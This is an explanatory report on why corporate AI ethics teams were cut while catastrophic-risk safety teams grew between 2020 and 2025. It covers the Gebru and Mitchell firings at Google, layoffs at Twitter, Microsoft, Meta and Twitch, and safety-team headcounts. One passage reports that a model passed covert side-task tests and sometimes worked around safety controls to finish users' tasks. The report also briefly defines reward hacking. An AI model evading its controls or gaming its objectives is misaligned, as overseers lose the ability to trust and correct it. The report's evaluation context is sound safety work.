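# Why AI ethics teams and catastrophic-risk safety teams fared differently at technology companies, 2020–2025

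## What did each kind of team do?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have employed two kinds of team to deal with the harm it may do. An AI ethics team, which many companies call a responsible AI team, works on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair treatment. A catastrophic-risk safety team, or safety team, works on the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm or escapes human control. Between 2020 and 2023 several large technology companies fired the leaders of their ethics teams, shrank the teams or dissolved them, while safety teams grew. In 2024 and 2025 safety teams also lost leaders and were reorganised. The difference may come from how each kind of team framed the problem, how useful its work was to the business, or who outside the company backed it. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the teams worked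 on and what they could make their companies do.

### Two typical tasks

A typical job for an ethics team is to test whether face-analysis software, which guesses facts such as a person's gender from a photograph, makes more errors for some people than for others. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports a well-known test of this kind, done when Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research. They first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection, so a product could score well on it and still fail most of those women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, had a dermatologist settle the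 skin-type labels, and ran three commercial products on it. The products got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 34.7% of cases, while no product's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 0.8%.

Microsoft sold one of the three products, and Fortune (2018) reported that the product's error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%. Microsoft's own fairness researchers then took on the same task inside the company, advising the product's engineers on how to detect bias, which data to collect and how to test a system before release. The engineers widened the training and test data, and Microsoft announced that error rates for people with darker skin had fallen by up to 20 times.

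A safety team typically tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would deceive the people overseeing it. Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), gives recent examples of both tests in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1. For the weapons test, it gave biology and chemistry specialists a version of the model without its usual refusals, which would have hidden what the model can do. The specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, which used virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human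 experts averaged 0.221.

To test for deception, Anthropic's staff gave Mythos 5.1 covert side tasks to see whether it could finish them undetected, and monitored its use inside the company. It was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at the covert tasks. In internal use, the monitors detected it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked, each time to finish a user's task, and found no long-running strategic deception.

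The two tasks rely on different evidence. An auditor of a face-analysis product knows the right answers and can count the errors made by a product customers already use. A safety team can't observe the catastrophe it worries about, so it measures abilities that might lead to one and infers the risk from those. That inference can be weak. For example, one of Anthropic's tests asks the model to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, and Anthropic now doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell.

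### Where the teams came from

Ethics teams grew out of research on algorithmic fairness and public anger at technology companies. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes years of largely fruitless outside pressure on Silicon Valley, followed in the late 2010s by a burst of hiring of "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics inside the firm. The scholarship behind the hiring drew on critical theory and the social study of science and technology, as well as computer science. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), where a safety researcher blames a failure on a badly specified objective, an ethics researcher sees a system that encodes and spreads older inequalities.

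*Contesting AI Safety*, in Tech Policy Press, traces the fear behind safety teams to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate the people who built them. In the 2000s and 2010s the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it into an argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument found support in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Engineers could do little with it until 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned it into a research agenda of five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a route its designers did not want. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check. Much of this research is called alignment, which means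 making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper, now heads Anthropic.

Companies brought in ethics staff largely in response to critics, whereas at least one frontier lab has a chief executive who had helped write the safety agenda.

### What a team can make a company do

Many of the groups in both histories were central teams, which sit outside the product teams and advise them or review their work. Central teams can hold very different powers. Microsoft, for example, divided these powers among several bodies.

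Microsoft's Aether committee had an advisory role to senior leadership, according to the company's 2020 document *Our approach to responsible AI*. Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the committee in 2016 and filled it with experts in research, engineering, law and policy. Groups of experts under Aether studied OpenAI's GPT-4 model months before its general release and sent detailed recommendations to the product teams, which decided whether to follow them.

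The Office of Responsible AI, which Aether helped set up in 2019, could make rules. With Aether's experts, it wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which lists what Microsoft's teams must do when they build and sell AI. The Standard led Microsoft to restrict who could buy the face-analysis product that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested and that fairness researchers had made more accurate. In 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition services and gave existing customers a year to get approval for their current uses.

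It is harder to establish who could block a release or a sale. From 2017, Microsoft sent projects to a Sensitive Uses review if they had a significant probability of injuring someone, affecting a person's legal position or access to things like credit and housing, or restricting human rights. The account of the *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website describes "potential gating" by the reviewers and reports that their guidance led the company to decline some customers' projects and limit others. In the early years, the reviewers took novel cases to the main committee, which took unsettled questions to senior leadership with several options and the drawbacks of each. This process gave the reviewers real influence over what Microsoft sold, but not a veto they could use against executives' wishes.

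The same caution applies to safety teams. Frontier labs publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and for what the company will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its framework. OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions about biology blocked because it feared that skilled attackers would disguise weapons work as ordinary research. In both cases a safety concern shaped the product, and the launch went ahead. A threshold in a framework commits the company to a response, but it does not necessarily give any team the power to stop a launch.

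Finally, a team may do research and have no say over products. Anthropic says its Interpretability team works to understand how language models operate internally, which is a scientific task. Such research changes a product when the people who build the product apply the findings, as Microsoft's face-analysis engineers did in 2018.

A single team may hold more than one of these powers, and its name doesn't reliably show which. What a company loses by closing a team depends on the powers that team held. The written rules stay in force if the company dismisses its advisers, but they may no longer have any effect, even though the document remains, if it dismisses the people who apply them.

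### How separate are the two fields?

Two large studies of research papers test whether ethics and safety researchers are different groups or the same people under different labels. Both count publications rather than employees, so they describe the pool companies hire from more than the teams themselves.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained typical safety or ethics terms and that a language model then judged to be mainly about one of the two subjects. They sorted the remaining 6,442 papers by vocabulary into pure safety, pure ethics and mixed. Only 9.5% were mixed. They sorted authors in the same way and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one field, well above the roughly 50% expected if authors from the pure safety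 and pure ethics groups were paired at random.

The 83.1% figure, however, fits the study's other numbers only if ties to mixed authors are left out. These authors, who have published on both subjects or on their overlap, make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. For each tie between the two groups, that makes about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83.1%, are within a group. The figure therefore shows that safety and ethics specialists seldom write with each other, but it doesn't cover the mixed authors between them.

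Roytburg and Miller's second finding is that few people link the fields, mostly because a few authors write with a great many people, as happens in most fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of such chains. The fields are also closer in co-author distance than talk of a schism suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. The share is only 15.0% among pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

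In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. They gathered the safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two labelled each paper with the risks it addresses and the remedies it proposes, based on its title and abstract.

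Some subjects belong almost wholly to one side. Only the ethics papers deal with a person's lack of recourse against an automated decision; the worry that an outsider might tamper with the reward signal from which an AI system learns is mostly confined to safety. Yet the fields share a good deal:

- how to explain what a model does, and how to tell whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure;
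- weak governance, and secrecy about training data;
- malicious use, which ethics researchers have taken up more recently;
- how to learn people's values and preferences and get a system to follow them, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call perhaps the most striking overlap.

The two fields share problems but rarely engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it joins the two sets of concerns. By their count, 95.4% of papers do not engage in any substantial way. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 try to connect them and 32 attack the other side. These smaller counts are uncertain, because agreement on a hand-checked sample was modest at first and improved only after the researchers had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. A cruder count,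 which needs less judgement, also found little engagement, with 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referring to the other field.

The studies support treating ethics and safety teams as distinct professional groups, but not the idea that they work on separate problems.

### Sorting the mixed cases

The two kinds of work overlap inside companies. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, which resembles an ethics team's work, but it studies frontier models at a company preoccupied with catastrophic risk. In March 2026 Anthropic put this team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, with its economists and its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. The unit, which began with around 30 people according to The Decoder, doesn't fit clearly into either category.

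Everyday product safety raises the same difficulty. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it tested both whether the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm and whether it refused requests for hateful content. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 cover bioweapons and concealment, as well as social bias, child safety and how the model responds to someone at risk of suicide. Staff who build filters for such products may use the same tools for weapons requests and racist ones.

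If AI safety means any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, the term is too broad for comparing how companies treated the two kinds of team, because it covers both. Under that definition, the fairness researchers at Microsoft were doing safety work. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines this simple view and notes that it fits poorly with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

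This report classifies teams by the harm that took up most of their work at the time, whatever the company called them. Ethics teams worked mainly on harms AI was already causing, and safety teams worked mainly on mass harm or loss of human control. Teams whose work was split, such as the Anthropic Institute or a product-safety group that handles both kinds of request, are mixed cases and count for neither side. A team's powers are a separate question, because a safety team that only does research and an ethics team that sets company rules differ in both focus and powers, and either difference might explain what became of them.

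## What happened to the AI ethics teams between 2020 and 2023?

Between December 2020 and January 2024, seven ethics teams at five companies lost their leaders, lost most of their staff or stopped existing as separate groups. Google parted with two team leaders after a conflict. Twitter and Twitch cut their teams in company-wide layoffs. Meta broke up two teams by moving most of their members into other groups, and Google later broke up another of its teams in a similar way. Microsoft moved most of its team into other groups and then laid off the rest.

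| Date | Team | Size before and after | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | About 12 people, then the same team without its two leaders | Leaders removed after a conflict | The team, inside a larger responsible AI group |
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 24, then none | Dispersed | A separate Responsible AI team |
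| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 in October 2022, then none | Dispersed, then cut in general layoffs | Office of Responsible AI and other groups |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | 18, then 1 | Cut in general layoffs | One employee |
| March 2023 | Twitch, responsible AI | A handful, then none | Cut in general layoffs | Product teams, now answerable for bias |
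| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Unclear | Dispersed | Former members in product and infrastructure groups |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Unclear | Split up | Former members in trust and safety |

### The paper behind the conflict at Google

Margaret Mitchell formed Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017 and the next year recruited Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, to co-lead it. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), an article in Wired, gives the fullest account of the team and its troubles. The team had a dozen or so members, including sociologists and anthropologists, and its main job was research. It influenced products mostly by persuasion. For example, after one member spoke quietly to a Gmail engineer, Google changed a feature that had suggested "he" in replies to messages about engineers. The team also devised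 model cards, short documents describing where a model works well and where it fails, which Google's cloud division adopted. It helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold much broader services.

The conflict began over language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the likely words in a given context. By October 2019 Google was using one, called BERT, in its search engine. In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the technology's future. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two started a paper on the risks of these models. Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and a graduate student joined them.

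In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They based their case on existing research rather than new experiments. They noted that BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during a model's training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released about a year later, had 175 billion.

Bender and colleagues began with the energy use and carbon emissions of training. An earlier study had estimated that one unusually demanding training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. A single training run for the basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues also objected to how the harms and benefits were distributed. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building comparable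 models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

Bender and colleagues also warned that a huge collection of training text from the internet may not represent people broadly, because some people write far more of the internet than others. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make this worse. The makers of another large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which also removed pages where gay and transgender people used such words about themselves. The paper's other warning was about "documentation debt", which builds up when a collection becomes too large for anyone to record what is in it, so nobody can trace a model's faults to their source.

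They also thought the race to build larger models was misdirecting research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT, and much of this work aimed to raise scores on tests of language understanding. Models could often get high scores by exploiting accidental cues in the test questions, so researchers might learn little about understanding from better scores. This argument has held up less well than the others, since developers later built far more capable systems largely by making models bigger.

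The title comes from their final argument. When people read fluent text, they assume that someone meant something by it. Bender and colleagues held that a language model only strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning, much as a parrot repeats sounds ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers who supply the meaning themselves are easy to mislead. Extremists could fill message boards with machine-written posts, and readers could miss the errors in a fluent mistranslation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

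Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the costs before starting a project, imagine how it might fail, and collect only as much text as they could document. They didn't ask companies to stop building language models. Google would have found the documentation request hard to accept, because the largest models already depended on collections of text that nobody had documented and perhaps nobody could.

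### How Gebru and Mitchell left

In late November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google's employees off it. Kacholia gave the objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, in a document that he could read aloud to Gebru but not give her. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the objections included claims that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper raised.

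Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's official reasons in an email to staff on 3 December. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Dean complained that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, while Google required two weeks for a review. He also complained that the paper ignored relevant research. He wrote that it discussed the environmental cost of large models without covering later work on making them efficient, and bias without covering recent attempts to reduce it.

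The procedural complaint may be accurate, but the circumstances make it less serious. Dean acknowledged in his email that someone at Google approved the paper for submission. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. Simonite found that Dean had known of the project since October and had told Gebru he would learn from reading it. Google researchers also questioned whether such reviews were normal. Nicolas Le Roux, who worked in the Montreal office, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

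Dean's complaint about missing research was at best partly right. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) is based on a copy of the draft, which had 128 references. The draft mentioned efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references, and the conference later accepted the paper. Authors usually fix gaps in their references by revising, so Dean's reasons would explain a request for changes much better than an order to withdraw the paper.

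Other explanations circulated inside Google. One employee told Simonite that resistance to a research project grew as it came closer to search and advertising, the company's oldest and most powerful businesses. Others suspected a rivalry with responsible AI teams that had closer ties to the product groups. Gebru had also clashed with managers for two years over Google's treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her combative. Simonite could not establish who decided to suppress the paper, or why. The public record leaves open whether Google was protecting a product, its managers had lost patience with a persistent critic, or both.

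There is also a dispute over whether Gebru resigned. On 1 December she emailed Kacholia, offering to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to limit the disruption to her team. That day she also wrote to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that housed her team. She accused the company of silencing marginalised people and urged her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, which she said made no difference.

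Kacholia replied the next evening. She rejected the offer and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Dean then told staff that the company accepted Gebru's decision to resign, while Gebru said that Google had fired her. Google has some basis for its version, since Gebru had set conditions for staying. But her departure was closer to a dismissal than to a resignation, because she had offered to leave later, after an orderly handover, and Google ended her employment at once and cited her conduct.

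Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a letter of protest. Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's removal, and she began gathering evidence, using a script to retrieve her notes about discrimination from her work email. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

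Nobody disputes that Google fired Mitchell, but its motive is contested. Google said it fired her for breaking security rules, not for the content of her research. However, the search that set off the investigation was part of the quarrel over Gebru, so her dismissal belongs to the same conflict. The two exits show that Google would remove the leaders of an ethics team after an open fight, but not that it wanted to stop the work altogether. Its next steps provide mixed evidence about that.

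### What Google kept

On 18 February 2021, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced a new centre for responsible AI within its research division. The announcement, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), named Croak, an engineering executive who had been at the company for six years, as the centre's head. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups that worked on ethics. The centre absorbed five or six teams, including what was left of Ethical AI. Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, resigned on 6 April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*).

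In May, Croak said that Google would double her group to 200 researchers over the coming years and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, would raise the budget of a team that checks code and products for harm (Mickle, 2021, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*). This implies that the group already had about 100 researchers, so the dozen people in Ethical AI were a small part of it.

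It is unclear whether Google kept the promise. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) reports that the company would not give figures for staff or funding. Croak said her teams were still growing. Alex Hanna, a researcher who had left Ethical AI in February 2022 for an institute Gebru had founded, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". A year later, the Financial Times reported that Google had cut some responsible AI jobs, but Google called the report inaccurate.

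Even if the group did grow, its researchers had less freedom than before. Dean announced firmer guidance on research priorities, and a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in another paper on language models and removed its references to Google's technology. Hanna described a slow approval process whose results depended on which reviewer a paper got. The reorganisation also did not give the group authority over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the group, told Tech Brew that other divisions did not have to get ethics reviews from it, although a few, such as YouTube, asked for them.

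### Teams cut in general layoffs

Twitter fired nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team, without any dispute over a paper. The team, called META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability) and unrelated to the company Meta, had been unusually open about its employer's faults. *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team*, an article in Wired, describes how Twitter let the team publish its findings in 2021 on a photo-cropping algorithm that seemed to favour white faces. The team also ran a "bias bounty", which offered prizes to outsiders who could find bias in Twitter's systems.

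Members of Twitter's AI ethics team expected Elon Musk to shut the team down, and they hurried to publish months of research in the weeks before he took over the company in late October 2022. By 4 November, according to Gizmodo, about half a dozen of them had announced on Twitter that they had lost their jobs, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, had posted a picture showing that she was locked out of her work email. The Washington Post later reported that Musk had laid off all but one of the team's 18 members.

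Posts by members of Twitter's AI ethics team suggest that they lost their jobs in the company's general layoffs. Chowdhury had expected to lose hers then and wished her followers a "happy layoff eve". Over the following months, Musk cut about three-quarters of Twitter's workforce. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) instead dates the team's cut to some days before the general layoffs, which would suggest that Musk singled it out. Twitter gave no public reason for closing this team in particular and did not answer the Post's questions.

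Chowdhury thought that hostility to ethics work played a part. In a comment published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she said that the work was scientific but people misread it as part of a "woke liberal agenda". Her account may well describe the mood around the takeover, but it doesn't establish why Musk closed the team. Duffy reported for CNN in *'It's an especially bad time'* that he also removed groups working on security, public policy and human rights.

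Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming platform. Women and people of colour had long complained that the platform was biased. In 2022 Twitch set up a responsible AI team to examine the algorithms that recommend streamers to viewers, and it asked streamers to fill in demographic surveys so it could look for discrimination. In late March 2023 it laid off about 400 of its 2,500 employees, including the handful of people on the team. Others who had worked on the problem as part of their jobs moved to different subjects.

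Twitch would not discuss its approach to AI and pointed to a blog post in which its chief executive blamed the economy for the layoffs. A former member of the team told the Post that the decision was "very much a step back". A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times, in a report reposted by Creatori di Futuro, that Twitch had made every team working on AI products responsible for bias. So Twitch no longer had anyone whose main job was to look for bias.

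A list of closed teams leaves out losses at companies that had no dedicated team. In summer 2022, Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off one of its only employees working full-time on fairness in machine learning. A former employee told the Post that this derailed a new working group on the subject. Snap replied that it had no dedicated ethics team but still invested in staff who worked on safe products.

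### Teams dispersed into other groups

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team two months before the cuts at Twitter. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set up the team in 2018 to help product teams find and address possible harms to society before a launch. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethicists, and consulted outside academics, privacy specialists and users. Its remit covered all of Meta's products, from Instagram to virtual-reality headsets, so it was only partly an AI ethics team. As an example of its influence, Zvika Krieger, who had led the team, told the Wall Street Journal that it was involved in the decision not to let people on Facebook's dating service filter matches by race, as Sinclair reports in *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*.

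On 8 September 2022, The Wall Street Journal broke the news that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. Meta's spokesman, Eric Porterfield, said that the company remained committed to the team's goals and that most of its members would do similar work elsewhere at Meta, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*. He did not guarantee them jobs. Meta said it made the change because teams devoted to particular issues would do better than one team covering many.

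Two other facts may help explain the timing. Meta was saving money after its first fall in revenue as a public company, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Krieger said the team had particular support from Michael Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, who had announced his departure the year before.

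Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is the best-documented case, because someone recorded the meeting at which an executive explained its reduction. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product teams apply the principles that the Office of Responsible AI issued. A former employee recalled that people didn't know what to do with the principles, so the team showed them and made rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. By 2022 it was studying the risks of building OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products, including an image generator that the team feared might harm artists.

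In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, told the team afterwards, in a meeting whose audio Platformer obtained, that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very high pressure on the company to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the organisation. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm that Microsoft's products had done to society. Montgomery refused because the pressures had not changed, but said the team was "evolving" rather than disappearing.

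Most members transferred within Microsoft. Those who stayed on the team found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them in an online meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Some reports date the closure to January, when Microsoft began cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. The team's last members lost their jobs in that round of layoffs but didn't learn this until March.

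The recording is strong evidence about the decision to reorganise the team, because an executive was explaining it to the people affected, with no public audience in mind, and he linked it directly to the hurry to release OpenAI's models. However, he was reporting what Scott and Nadella wanted, and neither speaks in the passages Platformer published. The recording is weaker evidence about the final cut five months later, when Microsoft was also reducing staff across the company. Members of the team said they had generally tried to support product development, and that executives lost interest in their long-term work as the company tried to ship AI tools faster than its rivals. They did not describe a dispute over a particular piece of research, like the one at Google.

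Much of Microsoft's other ethics work survived. The Office of Responsible AI remained, and Platformer counted three groups that still dealt with the risks of AI. Microsoft said it had expanded the Office and put more people inside product teams to make sure those teams followed its principles (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). A spokesman told the Post that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs and that hundreds across the company worked on these issues. Microsoft did not break that number down, so it is impossible to tell how many did the work that Ethics and Society had done.

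Few people lost their jobs in these closures because the teams were so small. Twitter laid off 17 members of its team, Microsoft fewer than ten and Twitch a handful, about thirty in all. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts the number of ethics staff affected across large technology companies in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of layoffs.

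The last two cases came after the wave of layoffs had peaked. Meta's Responsible AI team was separate from Responsible Innovation and outlasted it, but by 2023 Meta had decentralised the team and tied its staff more closely to the product groups. In March of that year Esteban Arcaute, the team's director, told Bove that responsible AI was still a priority. In November The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team. Most of its members moved to the generative AI product group, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

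In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, a different kind of group from the Meta team of the same name. It sat outside the research division and had no part in the dispute over Gebru's paper. Its staff reviewed Google's projects against the AI principles the company published in 2018, so they were closer to Google's product approvals than Gebru's researchers had been. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the team, had left that role, and part of the team moved to the trust and safety division, which deals with abuse of Google's products.

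## Did safety teams grow while ethics teams shrank, and is the comparison fair?

Safety teams grew in the years when companies were closing or breaking up their ethics teams. But most of that growth took place at different companies, which were hiring quickly for nearly every kind of job. Some of the contrast between the two kinds of team may therefore be due to differences between their employers.

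### Where the safety teams grew

The largest addition was a new company, Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, founded it in 2021, according to EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, writes that they left because they believed OpenAI took safety too lightly, especially the risk that AI might threaten human existence. By February 2026, Anthropic employed about 2,000 people.

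Not all of them should be counted as safety staff. The founders had already worked on AI at OpenAI, so at first Anthropic moved expertise from one company to another. Many of the people it hired later build, sell and run products, and it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. At least one critic within effective altruism disputes that the founders put safety first and argues that their research sped up AI development.

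OpenAI set up two new safety teams in 2023. Superalignment looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people, and Preparedness tested models for dangerous abilities. But OpenAI already employed alignment researchers, and the public record doesn't show how many members of the two teams were new hires.

Google DeepMind's figures are more useful because they follow one team over time. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, which had housed Timnit Gebru's team. Its AGI safety team works on technical ways to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. Together, these rates mean that the team nearly doubled in about twenty months.

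In absolute terms the change was small. A member of the team estimated that it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. Working backwards from the growth rates, it had 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and added 14 to 24. That is about as many people as were on the Responsible Innovation team that Meta broke up in 2022. The growth rates also depend on an arbitrary choice of whom to count, although the team member expected other choices to give similar results. The count excludes colleagues who work on the safety of current products or defend models against deliberate attack. Some of the 2023 growth may have come from Google Brain researchers who joined after the merger.

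Headcount is a poor measure of influence in this case, because the same few dozen people led the work on Google's safety framework, which covers models used across the company.

### How fast did the whole field grow?

One public estimate covers everyone who works on AI safety, inside or outside companies. It counts them in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full-time work.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
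|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 | 2 times |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 | 5 times |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 2.75 times |

For the 2025 figures, the estimator listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then essentially made an informed guess about each. The count includes only teams that work on safety full time, so it leaves out, for example, an engineer at a lab who spends one day a week on it.

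The published totals are weak evidence about company teams because they do not separate company staff from other staff. Of the roughly 700 full-time equivalents added in three years, about 400 were in policy, governance and advocacy, and many of the organisations doing that work are non-profits that rely on philanthropy. The technical count includes independent research groups as well as the labs.

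Even the doubling of technical research is uncertain. The 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. One reader noticed that the new data show more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old data showed fewer than 50. The growth curve in the 2025 estimate has the opposite error. It assumes that every organisation has had its present size since its founding, which overstates the size of the field in the early years and understates its growth. The curve rises by 21% a year, or 77% over three years. If these are the main errors, the technical field grew by between 77% and 100%.

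The AI safety field grew quickly, and at least one large company's safety team grew about as fast. Neither fact shows whether the companies gave safety a larger share of their resources.

### A larger team can be a smaller share

In her March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg's Parmy Olson gave what she called a rough estimate of the number of people working on safety at AI labs. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

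Mentat points out that the count has no stated definition of safety work. The total could change a good deal depending on whether it includes alignment research, attempts to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, the removal of abusive users, or policy work. The figure is good enough to show that safety staff are a few per cent of the workforce at these labs rather than a fifth, but not to support a comparison with someone else's count from another year.

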